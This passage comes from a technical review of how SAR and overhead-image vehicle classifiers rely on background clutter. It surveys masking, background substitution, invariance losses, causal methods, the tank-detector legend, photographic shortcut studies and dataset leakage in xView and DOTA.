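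Masks that remove the shadow also discard real information about the vehicle. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used CFAR masks that deleted both clutter and shadow. (It has the same lead authors as the study that measured clutter's share in eight networks.) The masks cut A-ConvNet's accuracy from 98.1% to 94.9% on the ordinary test, and from 96.7% to 91.4% on T72s with unfamiliar equipment. Li and colleagues attribute the second drop to the removal of the shadow, which shows the tank's gun barrel.

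The same masks raised A-ConvNet's accuracy from 89.5% to 93.6% at a depression angle of 30 degrees, and from 71% to 90% on very noisy chips. For the noisy chips, however, Li and colleagues took the masks from the noise-free originals, which a real system would not have.

### Networks that learn to find the vehicle

Li and colleagues' own network, HDANet, needs no mask at test time. An encoder turns the image into feature maps and a soft mask, a grid of values that should be high on the vehicle and zero elsewhere. The network multiplies the features by the mask and classifies the result. During training, a decoder also tries to outline the vehicle. The training minimises

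L = L(class) + L(align) + 0.1 L(segment) + 0.01 L(sparse)

The first term is the classification error. The second is smaller when two copies of a chip, altered by small rotations, added noise and randomly replaced pixels, produce similar features. The third compares the decoder's outline with a rough reference outline. The fourth penalises large masks, because a vehicle fills only a small part of the chip.

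The mask acts on features and has no hard edge, so a masking error may weaken part of the vehicle without deleting it. The reference outlines come from heatmaps of another trained network, VGG16, so nobody has to draw them. But if VGG16 relied on the ground, the outlines could include some of it. Li and colleagues average several heatmaps to reduce this problem.

Without such guidance, a learned mask may select the ground instead of the vehicle. Li and colleagues found that CBAM, a common attention module, gave clutter more weight than the vehicle in some MSTAR images. The module learns to emphasize whatever helps predict the label, which in MSTAR includes the clutter. In the 2024 study of self-attention, however, attention modules moved ResNet-18's heatmaps onto the vehicle, so the effect seems to depend on the network.

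IRASNet, Jang and colleagues' network, learns separate masks for the vehicle and its shadow and keeps both. A second component is trained to distinguish original simulations from altered copies by their features, and the rest of the network is trained to make this impossible. The aim is to find features that also hold for real images. After training on simulated images alone, IRASNet identified 96.7% of real images, compared with 90.9% for HDANet. Clutter accounted for 6% of its attribution, compared with 20% for HDANet.

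Both networks still lost accuracy in strong clutter. When Jang and colleagues reduced the signal-to-clutter ratio by 3 dB, IRASNet's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 70.4% and HDANet's from 88.9% to 62.5%.

*Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) describes SlotSAR, a network that learns to separate vehicles from clutter without mask labels. The paper reports state-of-the-art results on MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR.

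### Pasting vehicles onto other ground

In background substitution, a program cuts out the vehicle, usually with its shadow, and pastes it onto clutter from another image, keeping the original label. If each vehicle appears on enough different backgrounds during training, the background no longer predicts the vehicle's type.

Researchers also replace backgrounds to test networks, as in Geng and colleagues' swapped-clutter experiment. Peng and colleagues pasted MSTAR test vehicles onto clutter from large background scenes recorded by the same radar. Six networks with ordinary training scored 96% to 98% on the unaltered chips but 23% to 50% on the altered ones.

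Part of such a drop could come from the pasting itself, which leaves an unnatural edge around the vehicle. Jang and colleagues' results suggest that this effect is small. When they pasted real SAMPLE vehicles onto rural and urban clutter, their ResNet lost only 6 points, from 93.8% to 87.7%. It had trained on simulated images, so it could not have memorised the real grass under each vehicle. However, its training also included altered copies of those images, which may have made it more tolerant of edges.

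Pasting vehicles onto new backgrounds has a more basic weakness in radar images than in photographs, because the ground affects the vehicle's echo. Wet soil, for example, strengthens the double bounce between hull and ground. A pasted vehicle keeps the echoes from its original location and lacks the shadow or layover that trees in the new scene would add. A network may therefore do well on vehicles pasted into urban clutter and still fail on a car parked beside a real building.

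The target's outline can also reveal its class when the background is replaced. A network trained on pasted images may have learned to use the edge between the target and the new background, which would raise its score on test images made the same way.

### Making the features agree

Pasting targets onto new backgrounds gives the network more varied examples. Adding an invariance loss also penalises the network if its features change when only the background changes.

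For each training chip x, Peng and colleagues make a copy x′ with the same vehicle and shadow. They replace the clutter with random noise 80% of the time and with black otherwise. Both images pass through the network, whose last convolutional layer produces c feature maps. Let dⱼ be the mean squared difference between the two versions of map j. The penalty is a weighted average of these differences:

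L(align) = (1/c) Σⱼ wⱼdⱼ, where wⱼ = c dⱼ / Σᵢ dᵢ

The weights average 1 and are largest for the maps that change most with the ground. With two maps and differences of 0.1 and 0.9, the weights are 0.2 and 1.8, and the penalty is (0.02 + 1.62)/2 = 0.82. The second map supplies about 99% of it, so training concentrates on the features most sensitive to clutter. The full loss also includes the classification error on both images:

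L = ½ [error(x) + error(x′)] + λ L(align)

Peng and colleagues set λ to 1 and started from networks already trained on ordinary chips. The table gives accuracy before and after this extra training. The swapped-clutter figures come from subtracting the reported drops.

| Network | Ordinary test, before | Ordinary test, after | Swapped clutter, before | Swapped clutter, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
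| A-ConvNet | 97.9% | 98.0% | 50.3% | 97.1% |
| AM-CNN | 97.7% | 97.6% | 48.8% | 97.1% |
| MVGGNet | 97.0% | 96.5% | 27.3% | 96.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 98.4% | 97.1% | 41.7% | 96.0% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 23.4% | 90.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 33.2% | 94.1% |

The method lowered accuracy on the ordinary test by at most 1.3 points and recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to swapped clutter. It needs outlines only in training, when the vehicle types are known. The real clutter used in the swaps was also new to the networks, whose extra training had used only noise and black backgrounds.

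Most of the gain seems to come from the altered images. With λ set to zero, ResNet-18 trained on both versions of each chip without the penalty. Adding the penalty raised its accuracy on swapped clutter by a little over 4 points, out of the 54-point gain in the table. Using both noise and black backgrounds beat using only one of them, by 2 points in one case and 37 in the other.

The benefit was smaller when the clutter became 3 dB brighter. ResNet-18, ShuffleNetV2 and MobileNetV2 still lost 17 to 22 points, while the three networks designed for radar lost 2 to 5. When Jang and colleagues tested the same method after training on simulated images, it lost 41 points. The method's robustness to strong clutter seems to depend on the network and the training data.

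*Dual Contrastive Learning Model Based Background Debiasing in SAR ATR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to contrastive learning, which learns features without class labels. The standard method, SimCLR, makes two altered copies of each image and trains a network to give the two copies similar features and different images dissimilar ones. Both copies show the same ground, so the network can match them by the ground alone.

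Zhang and colleagues train a model not to rely on the background. Their method makes the model's representations more similar for images of the same vehicle on different backgrounds, and less similar for images of different vehicles on the same background. A constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector separates the vehicle from the ground in the training images. On the ordinary test, their method scored 96.2%, within 0.1 points of SimCLR, a standard contrastive learning method. When they gave each test vehicle the background of a randomly chosen class, their method scored 94.4% and SimCLR scored 54.4%.

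This test shows that the network no longer follows a misleading background, but the backgrounds were still MSTAR grass. The average also hides a drop in accuracy on the BRDM2, from 97.4% to 82.8%. The network labelled about half of the misclassified BRDM2 chips as the 2S1.

### Causal methods

Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, treat the background as a confounder, something that distorts the relationship between the vehicle's features and the label. They want to estimate what the label would be if the vehicle's features, X, were set independently of the background. In the notation of causal inference, this is

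P(Y | do(X)) = Σᵢ P(Y | X, Fᵢ) P(Fᵢ)

where Y is the label and the Fᵢ are groups of features that the network has extracted. In practice, a second network gives every feature a weight, which should be high for the vehicle and low for the ground. The training loss is the ordinary classification error plus λ times the error after this weighting.

The weakness is that the loss does not distinguish the ground from the target. The method uses neither masks nor altered backgrounds, and both terms of the loss reward correct labels on the original chips. If a feature of the grass helps to predict those labels, the loss does not push the second network to give it a low weight.

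Dong and colleagues report higher accuracy on the ordinary test for all four networks they tried. For example, VGG16 rose from 92.8% to 98.6% and A-ConvNet from 98.4% to 99.2%. The ground is a useful cue in that test, so these gains do not show that the networks used it less. A second network could also raise accuracy just by making the classifier more powerful.

Dong and colleagues expected a gain because VGG16 and ResNet-18 had done better in an experiment when given only the central part of each chip. This seems to conflict with other studies, in which removing clutter caused small losses. However, Dong and colleagues trained these two networks without augmentation, and their full-chip scores of 93% and 96% were low for MSTAR. Extra pixels may reduce the accuracy of such a network even if they contain a clue to the label.

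A test on T72s gives better evidence. The network trained on one T72 from Alabama and three other types of vehicle, then had to recognise five more T72s. Four of these came from Florida, as did the BRDM2, one of the other training types. The method raised VGG16's accuracy by 2 to 8 points on the four Florida tanks, but by only 0.5 points on the fifth, which came from Alabama. Either less reliance on the ground or better tolerance of different equipment would produce this pattern. Ordinary VGG16 also already recognised 88% to 96% of the Florida images, so the ground was not misleading it much.

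*Background Debiased SAR Automatic Target Recognition via a Novel Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2024) later extended the experiments to an aircraft dataset and noted that the method does not slow the network down at test time.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A New Causal Inference Framework for SAR Target Recognition*, estimate how much the background contributes to a network's prediction and remove that part, without adding any trainable parameters. They report that this improved several existing networks on MSTAR and SAMPLE images with backgrounds unlike those in training. Neither dataset has vehicles imaged among buildings or trees, so the results do not cover surroundings that change the vehicle's own echo.

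### Results on new ground

Li and colleagues ran the test that the public MSTAR data allows on real, unseen terrain. They trained the networks on 1,772 chips of three vehicles in one Florida grassland scene and tested them on the same vehicles in two other scenes. The last column shows accuracy on the ordinary ten-class test.

| Network | New grass, 3 classes | Ordinary test, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|
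| A-ConvNet | 69.1% | 98.1% |
| A-ConvNet with CFAR masks | 85.3% | 94.9% |
| ECCNet | 76.9% | 98.7% |
| ECCNet with CFAR masks | 83.4% | 96.7% |
| HDANet | 94.8% | 99.6% |

When the scene changed to another grass field, A-ConvNet misidentified nearly a third of the vehicles, even with only three types to choose from. The vehicles' configurations also changed between scenes, but A-ConvNet had remained accurate when equipment changed in the T72 test. Simple masks raised accuracy by 16 points in the new scene and lowered it by 3 on the ordinary test. This is good evidence that segmentation helps on new ground, at least when the ground is open grass and the vehicle stands out.

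HDANet did best on both tests, but its masks account for only part of its lead. Li and colleagues added the network's components in stages. The basic design, with no mask or alignment, scored 86.6% on the new grass, 17 points more than A-ConvNet. Augmentation added 0.5 points, the mask 5.2 and the alignment 2.5. The mask and alignment also reduced the standard deviation between runs from 4.1 points to 0.7.

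The same experiment casts doubt on the common practice of treating a fall in clutter's Shapley value as evidence that a method will cope with new surroundings. HDANet had the lowest clutter share, 15%, and the highest accuracy. But among the five other networks without CFAR masks, the two with the lowest shares, 26% and 28%, were the least accurate on new grass, and ECCNet, with a share of 47%, was the most accurate. The networks differ in many other ways, so this does not show that using clutter helps, but it does show that methods still need testing on new ground even when their clutter share on familiar ground is low.

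The scene test in ATRNet-STAR is harder, and HDANet scored 33.6%, the best result among the ten networks that Liu and colleagues compared. On the random split, HDANet scored 89.1% and the best network scored 96.4%. Ignoring the background does not fully explain this gap, because seven of the other networks, including the best one, had been pretrained on other images and HDANet had not.

HDANet had an advantage only when the scene changed, and even then it misidentified two-thirds of the vehicles. When the depression angle changed, it scored 32.9%, 10 points behind ConvNeXt, and when the azimuth changed, it scored 16.4%, nearly 13 points behind the best network. One would expect this pattern from a method that mainly suppresses the surroundings.

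Learned segmentation therefore has the best evidence of transfer to new scenes, and CFAR masks have some evidence on open grass. Invariance losses have strong results on pasted images, but neither Peng and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested them on vehicles imaged in a new place. The causal methods have even less evidence. Shaya points out that the studies of background bias before ATRNet-STAR all used MSTAR, mostly with small networks and single training runs.

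Peng and colleagues' loss would be a good candidate for the ATRNet-STAR scene test. The dataset has bounding boxes but no outlines, so a program would first have to segment the training vehicles. These stand on sandstone and bare soil, where segmentation should be easiest. The method needs no outlines for the test images, which show vehicles among buildings and trees.

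## Background reliance in ordinary photographs and what carries over to radar

The worry that a neural network might recognise tanks by their surroundings is older than MSTAR. It spread through a probably untrue story about photographs, but researchers have since measured similar errors in photographs of animals and everyday objects. Several of these results also hold for radar, but nobody seems to have tested the others there.

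### The story of the tank detector

In a well-known version of the story, the US Army trained a network to distinguish photographs of a forest with partly hidden tanks from photographs of the same forest without them. The network did well on photographs held back from training but failed on a new set. Someone then noticed that the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

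Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected many versions of the story and looked for its source. Six of them show how much the details vary:

| Year | What the network had to tell apart | What it had learned instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Woods with and without tanks | Sunny (tanks) or cloudy weather |
| 1998 | Woods with and without tanks | Cloudy (tanks) or sunny weather |
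| 2002 | Friendly and enemy tanks | Clear or fuzzy photographs |
| 2006 | Real tanks and plywood copies | Clear or overcast sky |
| 2011 | Forest with and without camouflaged tanks | A difference in how the film was developed |
| 2012 | A range with and without tanks | Morning or afternoon shadows |

None of the versions leads back to a report of the experiment. The earliest printed versions Branwen found are from 1992, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published the story twice, once as a "legend" and once without that word. Jeff Kaufman searched separately in *Detecting Tanks* and ruled out one widely used dataset as the origin because the story was already in print by 1992.

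Two real events may have inspired it. In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The group's 1964 paper mentions no failure, and an earlier report describes a filter that removes overall brightness. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in 2013 that, about half a century earlier, he had attended a talk on a network that detected tanks. He had objected that one picture was sunny and the other cloudy, so the network might only be measuring brightness.

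Fredkin did not say that anyone had checked. Branwen concludes that, through retelling, people came to present the objection as fact. This is plausible, but Fredkin did not name the speaker, so the link to Kanal's project is a guess. The classified reports also make it hard to prove that no such failure occurred.

Branwen thinks modern networks are unlikely to make this particular mistake, because researchers usually standardise brightness and train on images from many people and places. MSTAR images can be standardised for brightness, but they don't come from many people and places. Shaya removed differences in overall brightness between chips, and the network still identified most of the vehicles from the ground around them.

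Branwen quotes a documented case that resembles MSTAR more closely than the tank story does. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, and a heatmap showed that the classifier was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich's advice was to "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for". For MSTAR, that would have meant moving each vehicle between randomly chosen parking places.

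### What experiments on photographs found

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a simple classifier to identify which of twelve collections a photograph came from. With 1,000 training images per collection, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. On cropped pictures of cars from five collections, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Cropping had removed most of the surroundings, but the cars themselves still differed, with many side views in one collection and many racing cars in another.

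Such a signature becomes a shortcut only when it correlates with the label, as it partly does in MSTAR, where most vehicle types come from only one of the two collections. Even without that correlation, it can limit what a classifier learns. When Torralba and Efros trained car classifiers on one collection and tested them on others, average precision fell from 53.4% to 27.5%.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately created the most famous example of a background shortcut in *Why Should I Trust You?* They trained a classifier on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom. They wanted to know whether people would notice the shortcut. Of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier at first and 12 mentioned snow as a possible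 cue. After seeing LIME explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

This experiment therefore shows that explanations can expose a shortcut, but not how often shortcuts arise by accident. Retellings tend to omit this distinction. For example, an article from the University of California, Irvine, describes a student's classifier that "seemed to work" at first.

Ribeiro and colleagues also give an unplanned example from text, a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It scored 94.0% on the usual test but 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. After the researchers removed many of the misleading features by hand, it scored 88.6% on the usual test and 69.0% on the web pages, so anyone choosing by the usual test would have picked the original classifier, which did worse on the web pages.

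*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) separated the effect of the background from that of the object in photographs. The researchers grouped part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into nine classes such as dogs, fish and vehicles. Networks trained and tested with the object removed classified about 40% to 50% of images correctly, compared with 11% by chance. The researchers also pasted objects onto other backgrounds. The table gives results for ResNet-50, trained on full photographs of either the nine classes or all of ImageNet.

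| Test images | Trained on nine classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Background only | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Object on another background from its own class | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% | 76.3% |

The images in the last two rows all contain pasted objects, so the difference between the rows (14.3 points for one network and 6.0 for the other) comes from the background's class, not from unnatural edges. The worst case was far worse than these averages, since for 87.5% of the objects Xiao and colleagues could find a background that made a network answer with the background's class.

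Training on objects with random backgrounds largely removed the dependence on background. It raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 17.3 points and cut accuracy on backgrounds alone to 15%, but it also somewhat reduced accuracy on the original photographs.

Photographs from wildlife cameras can test background reliance without artificially pasted images. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 photographs from 20 fixed cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a network on photographs taken at ten sites on even-numbered days, then tested it on photographs from the same sites on odd-numbered days and on photographs from nine new sites. Its error rate was 19.1% at the familiar sites and 41.0% at the new ones.

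Cropping the photographs to the animal reduced these errors to 8.1% at familiar sites and 19.6% at new ones. The gap fell from 22 points to 11, so the surroundings probably explain part of it. Cropping also removes the need to find a small animal in the frame, which may be why it helped at familiar sites too. Adding more photographs from the same ten sites barely reduced the remaining gap. The network identified 83.0% of the cropped animals at new sites when trained on half of the photographs and 83.4% when trained on all of them.

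Later work has not removed the problem. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) cites a drop in accuracy to 81.8% when a model trained on US photographs was tested on Canadian photographs of the same species. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) and *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) treat testing at new sites as necessary, because a random split overstates how well a model will do there.

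### Why networks learn the background

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains these results by the rules that can fit a training set. In its toy example, a network must distinguish stars from moons. The stars are always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons at the top left or bottom right, so shape and position each give the right answer on every training image and on every test image made the same way. A simple network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed.

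The data create the opportunity, but the training method affects which rule a network learns. Geirhos and colleagues name the network's design, its training data, the error it minimises and the way it reduces that error. The usual classification error favours stopping at the first cue that works. If a network gives the correct class a probability p, the gradient of this error with respect to that class's raw score is

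p − 1

The gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the correct label, from 0.5 when it gives that label a probability of 0.5 to 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. If the ground alone makes a network 99% sure of every training label, very little gradient remains for learning about the vehicle. This fits the finding that clutter's share of A-ConvNet's decisions on MSTAR rose early in training, although the vehicle's share was still larger at the end.

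### Recent vision and vision-language models

Newer models still depend on the background. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects from ImageNet onto 1,137 backgrounds after removing the original objects and painting over the gaps. They ranked the pairings by how closely classifiers associate the object's class with the background's original class. In all 35 models tested, accuracy fell as the classes became less related, typically by 9 to 19 points between the most and least related pairings.

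Six representative models, shown only a background, named the missing object 13.3% of the time when choosing among 1,000 classes. On average, accuracy fell as the object became less related to the background, but it rose on a minority of backgrounds, more often human settings than natural ones.

The 35 models included versions of CLIP, which learns from photographs and their captions. An early test in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land. According to *From What to How* (2025), CLIP resists misleading correlations better than simple classifiers do, and larger versions resist them better than smaller ones.

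Some errors in unusual settings have causes other than the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) removed the backgrounds from a dataset of animals in common and uncommon surroundings, and CLIP still did worse on the animals from uncommon ones. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes only a small fraction of CLIP's errors to the background. Similarly, most of the performance drop in new scenes on ATRNet-STAR remained after Shaya removed the surroundings.

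Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, give mixed results. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), removing the background raised LLaVA's accuracy at naming objects from 62% to 71% but lowered InternVL's from 91% to 76%. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 such models and two object detectors, which did worse when objects appeared in unexpected settings or were missing from expected ones.

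*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models on 124 misleading correlations and found that even the best models often relied on them. Further training on synthetic examples helped with correlations the models had not been trained on, but lowered their overall performance. It is unclear how far these results apply to the newest models.

### Useful context and accidents of collection

Using the background can be reasonable. A blurred shape in the sea is more likely to be a fish than a dog. Xiao and colleagues point out that people also use context, and that it may be necessary when the object is hard to see. A background cue is a shortcut if it no longer predicts the class where the system will be used.

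An illustrative calculation shows what happens when it does not. If the vehicle and the ground give independent evidence about the type, a classifier should combine them as

odds = prior odds × evidence from vehicle × evidence from ground

Suppose T62 and T72 tanks are equally common, and the echoes from one vehicle favour the T62 by 20 to 1. Suppose also that the type of grass under it was 50 times as common under the T72 in training. A classifier that combines the two gets odds of 20 to 50, or 2.5 to 1 in favour of the T72. On the test range, the factor of 50 is correct and raises accuracy. On new ground, the type of grass is unrelated to the type of tank, so the factor should be 1 and the classifier should choose the T62.

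In MSTAR the background cue is almost certainly an accident of how the data were collected. There is no known reason for T62s to stand on different grass from T72s, and parking them elsewhere would have produced a different association between vehicle and background. Trucks may well be more common on roads than tanks are, and a field system might use that, but a classifier cannot learn it from MSTAR because all the vehicles stood on grass. Relying on roads would also be fragile, since an opponent can park a tank on one.

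Some cases are harder to classify. Branwen describes a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to diagnose a tumour if the photograph contained a ruler, because dermatologists tend to measure the marks that worry them. The ruler is useful evidence as long as dermatologists keep doing this, but a ruler present for another reason could cause a false alarm.

Wildlife cameras raise a similar problem. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) argues that the usual focus on new sites does not match what ecologists need. If a camera stays in one place, knowledge of its background may remain useful. But vegetation and the mix of species change with the seasons. Beery and colleagues alternated training and test days to keep these changes out of their comparison.

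### How radar chips differ from photographs

People can often guess the shortcut in photographs because they can see it. Snow is easy to spot by its colour, and nearly half the students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study mentioned it without any help. MSTAR chips have no colour, and speckle makes one patch of grass look much like another. A heatmap can show that a network used the grass, but not which property of the grass mattered.

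Speckle in radar images changes with the viewing angle, so a network that uses the ground probably has to rely on its average properties, such as texture. In photographs from a fixed camera, the background stays nearly the same, so a network could match individual branches or stones.

The background is a much stronger cue in MSTAR because the dataset has few scenes and vehicles. Xiao and colleagues had 5,045 training photographs per class, showing many objects in many places, so a typical background was only a partial clue. Most vehicle types in MSTAR are represented by a single vehicle, apparently on one patch of ground. This may be why the background-only score is higher on MSTAR, at 73%, than on the nine ImageNet classes, even though every MSTAR background is grass.

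When an object is removed from a photograph, the size of the removed area indicates the size of the object. A network that Xiao and colleagues trained only on cut-out objects scored about 23% on background-only images, roughly twice the chance level, apparently by using this information. MSTAR vehicles are centred and at a common scale, so Shaya could avoid this problem by covering them all with the same square.

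The effect of pretraining on photographs is harder to assess. Xiao and colleagues' networks relied less on the background after training on all of ImageNet, but neither the finer classes nor the larger number of images explained much of the difference. The closest evidence from MSTAR is ConvNeXt-Tiny's lower clutter share, which is weak evidence. Photographs contain no speckle, so there is little reason to expect the same benefit in radar. SARATR-X, which was pretrained on radar images instead, identified even more vehicles from the ground alone.

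### Which findings hold for radar

| Finding in photographs | Closest radar result | Reproduced in radar? |
|---|---|---|
| The background alone often predicts the class | 73% on MSTAR and 63% on ATRNet-STAR | Yes |
| Changing the background lowers accuracy | Six MSTAR networks lost 48 to 73 points on swapped clutter | Yes |
| Training on altered backgrounds restores accuracy | The same networks recovered most of the loss | Yes, for pasted vehicles |
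| Accuracy falls in new places even after cropping | A 64-point drop on ATRNet-STAR | Yes, in one dataset |
| Pretraining on photographs reduces reliance | A lower clutter share in ConvNeXt-Tiny | Weak evidence from one network |
| More accurate networks depend less on the background | The most accurate of eight MSTAR networks had the highest clutter share | No |
| Accuracy declines steadily as the background becomes less related | None | Untested |
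| Vision-language models do worse in unexpected settings | None | Untested |

The studies may disagree about more accurate networks because the background is a stronger cue in MSTAR than in ImageNet. Backgrounds in ImageNet identify fewer than half of the objects, so a network that scores above 95% must also be good at recognising objects. On MSTAR, a network can score much higher by using the ground, so a high score requires less ability to recognise vehicles. The studies also measured dependence differently, one by swapping backgrounds and the other with Shapley values, so the contrast between them is only suggestive.

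Two of the analogies would be fairly easy to test. To look for the steady decline, researchers could paste vehicles onto ground that differs more and more from the training ground in brightness or texture. This physical scale would replace Bersch and colleagues' scale of related classes, because no type of grass is more closely related to a T72 than another. Ramirez and colleagues have already trained a vision-language model to name MSTAR vehicles, but they tested it only on ordinary chips. Running the same model on chips with swapped clutter would show whether it depends on the ground as much as the smaller networks do.

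## Background and context in satellite and aerial photograph datasets

Armed forces also look for vehicles in overhead photographs from satellites, aircraft and drones. Much of the public research uses the xView and DOTA datasets, which cover far more places than MSTAR. Aircraft in these datasets are still usually on aprons and ships on water, so a network can use the surroundings as a cue. Researchers have measured how poorly networks perform in new places, but there is much less evidence on how much of this is due to the surroundings.

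### What xView and DOTA contain

xView comes from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit Experimental and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). They assembled it to encourage new methods for national security and disaster response, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022). Lam, Kuzma and colleagues (2018), in *xView*, describe how they chose mines, ports, airfields, towns and countryside on several continents. DOTA began with 2,806 images, which Xia, Bai and colleagues (2017), in *DOTA*, took from Google Earth and other sources. Ding, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Object Detection in Aerial Images*, expanded it into the version in the table.

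| | xView | DOTA-v2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | WorldView-3 satellites | Google Earth, two Chinese satellite series, aircraft over Rotterdam |
| Width of a pixel on the ground | 0.3 m | 0.1 to 4.5 m |
| Images | 1,413 | 11,268 |
| Labelled objects | About 1 million | 1,793,658 |
| Classes | 60 | 18 |
| Typical tile | 300 pixels, no overlap | 1,024 pixels, overlapping by 200 |

Published counts of xView's images also include 1,127 and 846. The count of 846 probably leaves out both test sets, because it is 60% of 1,413 and the training set makes up 60% of the dataset. The organisers withheld the labels of one test set for a competition, so some researchers make their own from the public images. *Geography-Aware Self-Supervised Learning* (2020), for example, used 700 of the 846 images for training and 146 for testing.

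DOTA-v2.0 and xView are both very unbalanced. Small vehicles make up 69% of the objects in DOTA-v2.0, which has only 893 helicopters and 611 helipads. Its 8,462 new images added 60 helicopters to the 833 in the previous version. In xView, the most common classes have hundreds of thousands of examples and the rarest has fewer than 1,000, according to *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025).

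Neither dataset has a class for tanks or any other specifically military vehicle. They are useful to military researchers because they are large and public, and because civilian trucks, ships and aircraft present some of the same difficulties as military ones when seen from above. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) similarly takes detectors trained on VisDrone, a civilian drone dataset, and tests them on newly collected military images, some with small or partly hidden targets. The study merges civilian and military vehicles into one class, so it measures whether a detector can find a tank but not whether it can tell a tank from a bus.

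*RRS-10K* (2026), a benchmark of rare overhead scenes, cites two military datasets, MAR20 for aircraft and another for detailed types of vehicle. *LEVIRDet* (2026) introduces a general overhead dataset with 159 categories. There seem to be no published background-only scores for any of these datasets, or for xView or DOTA.

### Finding objects among the background

Unlike an MSTAR classifier, a detector receives a whole scene and must locate the objects in it. It scores each candidate location and reports those above a threshold.

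An object's surroundings can cause two kinds of error that a chip test does not measure. If the detector has learned that aircraft stand on aprons, an apron may push a service truck's score over the detection threshold and cause a false alarm, while a field may keep a real aircraft's score below the threshold and cause a miss.

Mundhenk, Konjevod and colleagues (2016), in *A Large Contextual Dataset for Classification, Detection and Counting of Cars*, used one network to classify image chips and to detect cars in large scenes. It classified 99.14% of test chips correctly as having or not having a car in the centre. Across ten scenes, each with more than 50,000 positions to check, it found 250 of 260 cars and raised 20 false alarms. At the chip error rate, it would have made over 400 errors per scene, but the researchers had deliberately filled the chip test with objects that resemble cars,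 and most ground is easier to classify.

The amount of empty ground in a test also affects the score. Suppose a detector finds 90 vehicles in ten crowded images and raises 10 false alarms, so 90% of its reports are correct. If the tester adds 90 empty images and the detector raises false alarms at the same rate per image, it will raise 100 in total, and only 47% of its reports will be correct. Labelled objects fill 6.6% of the area of the early Google Earth images in DOTA, which show selected places with many objects, but only 0.3% of the Chinese satellite scenes, which Ding and colleagues consider closer to real use.

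Lam and colleagues noticed that their detectors did best on large objects with uniform surroundings. Average precision was 61% to 67% for passenger and cargo planes, most of which stood on runways with similar backgrounds. It was 36% to 41% for small cars, although xView has far more of them. This is weak evidence of a shortcut, because planes are also bigger and have a distinctive shape, and plain concrete makes any object easier to see. Counting how often the detectors report planes on empty aprons, and how often they miss planes pasted onto fields, would help separate these explanations.

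### Sites and tiles shared by training and test sets

Most detectors can't process a whole satellite scene at once, so scenes are cut into tiles. The largest scenes in DOTA-v2.0 are about 29,200 by 27,620 pixels, or roughly 24 by 22 km on the ground, and each yields about 1,200 tiles. Neighbouring tiles overlap so that an object cut by the edge of one can appear whole in the next.

When tiles overlap, assigning them to training and testing at random can put parts of the test imagery in the training set. In the first DOTA experiments, each tile shared half its area with each of four neighbours. If 80% of these tiles were randomly assigned to training, almost every test tile would have at least one of those neighbours in the training set. Xia and colleagues avoided this by dividing the original images between the sets before cutting them into tiles.

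Splitting a dataset by image can put parts of the same site in both the training and test sets. Lam and colleagues laid a grid over each xView site and saved every square kilometre that touched it, usually from a single satellite pass, then split the dataset by image. One half of an airfield could therefore be in the training set and the other in the test set, with the same concrete, light and weather. If a site has four squares and 83% of all squares go to training at random, as in the 700/146 split, a test square has a 99.5% chance of sharing its site with at least one training square.

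The leak matters most for rare classes, which may come from only a few sites. A detector could learn the colour of the ground at one port instead of what a container crane looks like. Apparently no one has measured how much this adds to xView scores. An outsider would find it even harder to check in DOTA-v2.0, which leaves out the images' locations. Xia and colleagues did record coordinates and dates to exclude duplicates, but two different images of one harbour would pass that check.

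Image style could also be a shortcut. The Chinese satellite images in DOTA-v2.0 are greyscale and fairly coarse, while the images from Google Earth and Rotterdam are often in colour. If most examples of a class came from one source, a network could use the colour or sharpness of that source's images to identify the class.

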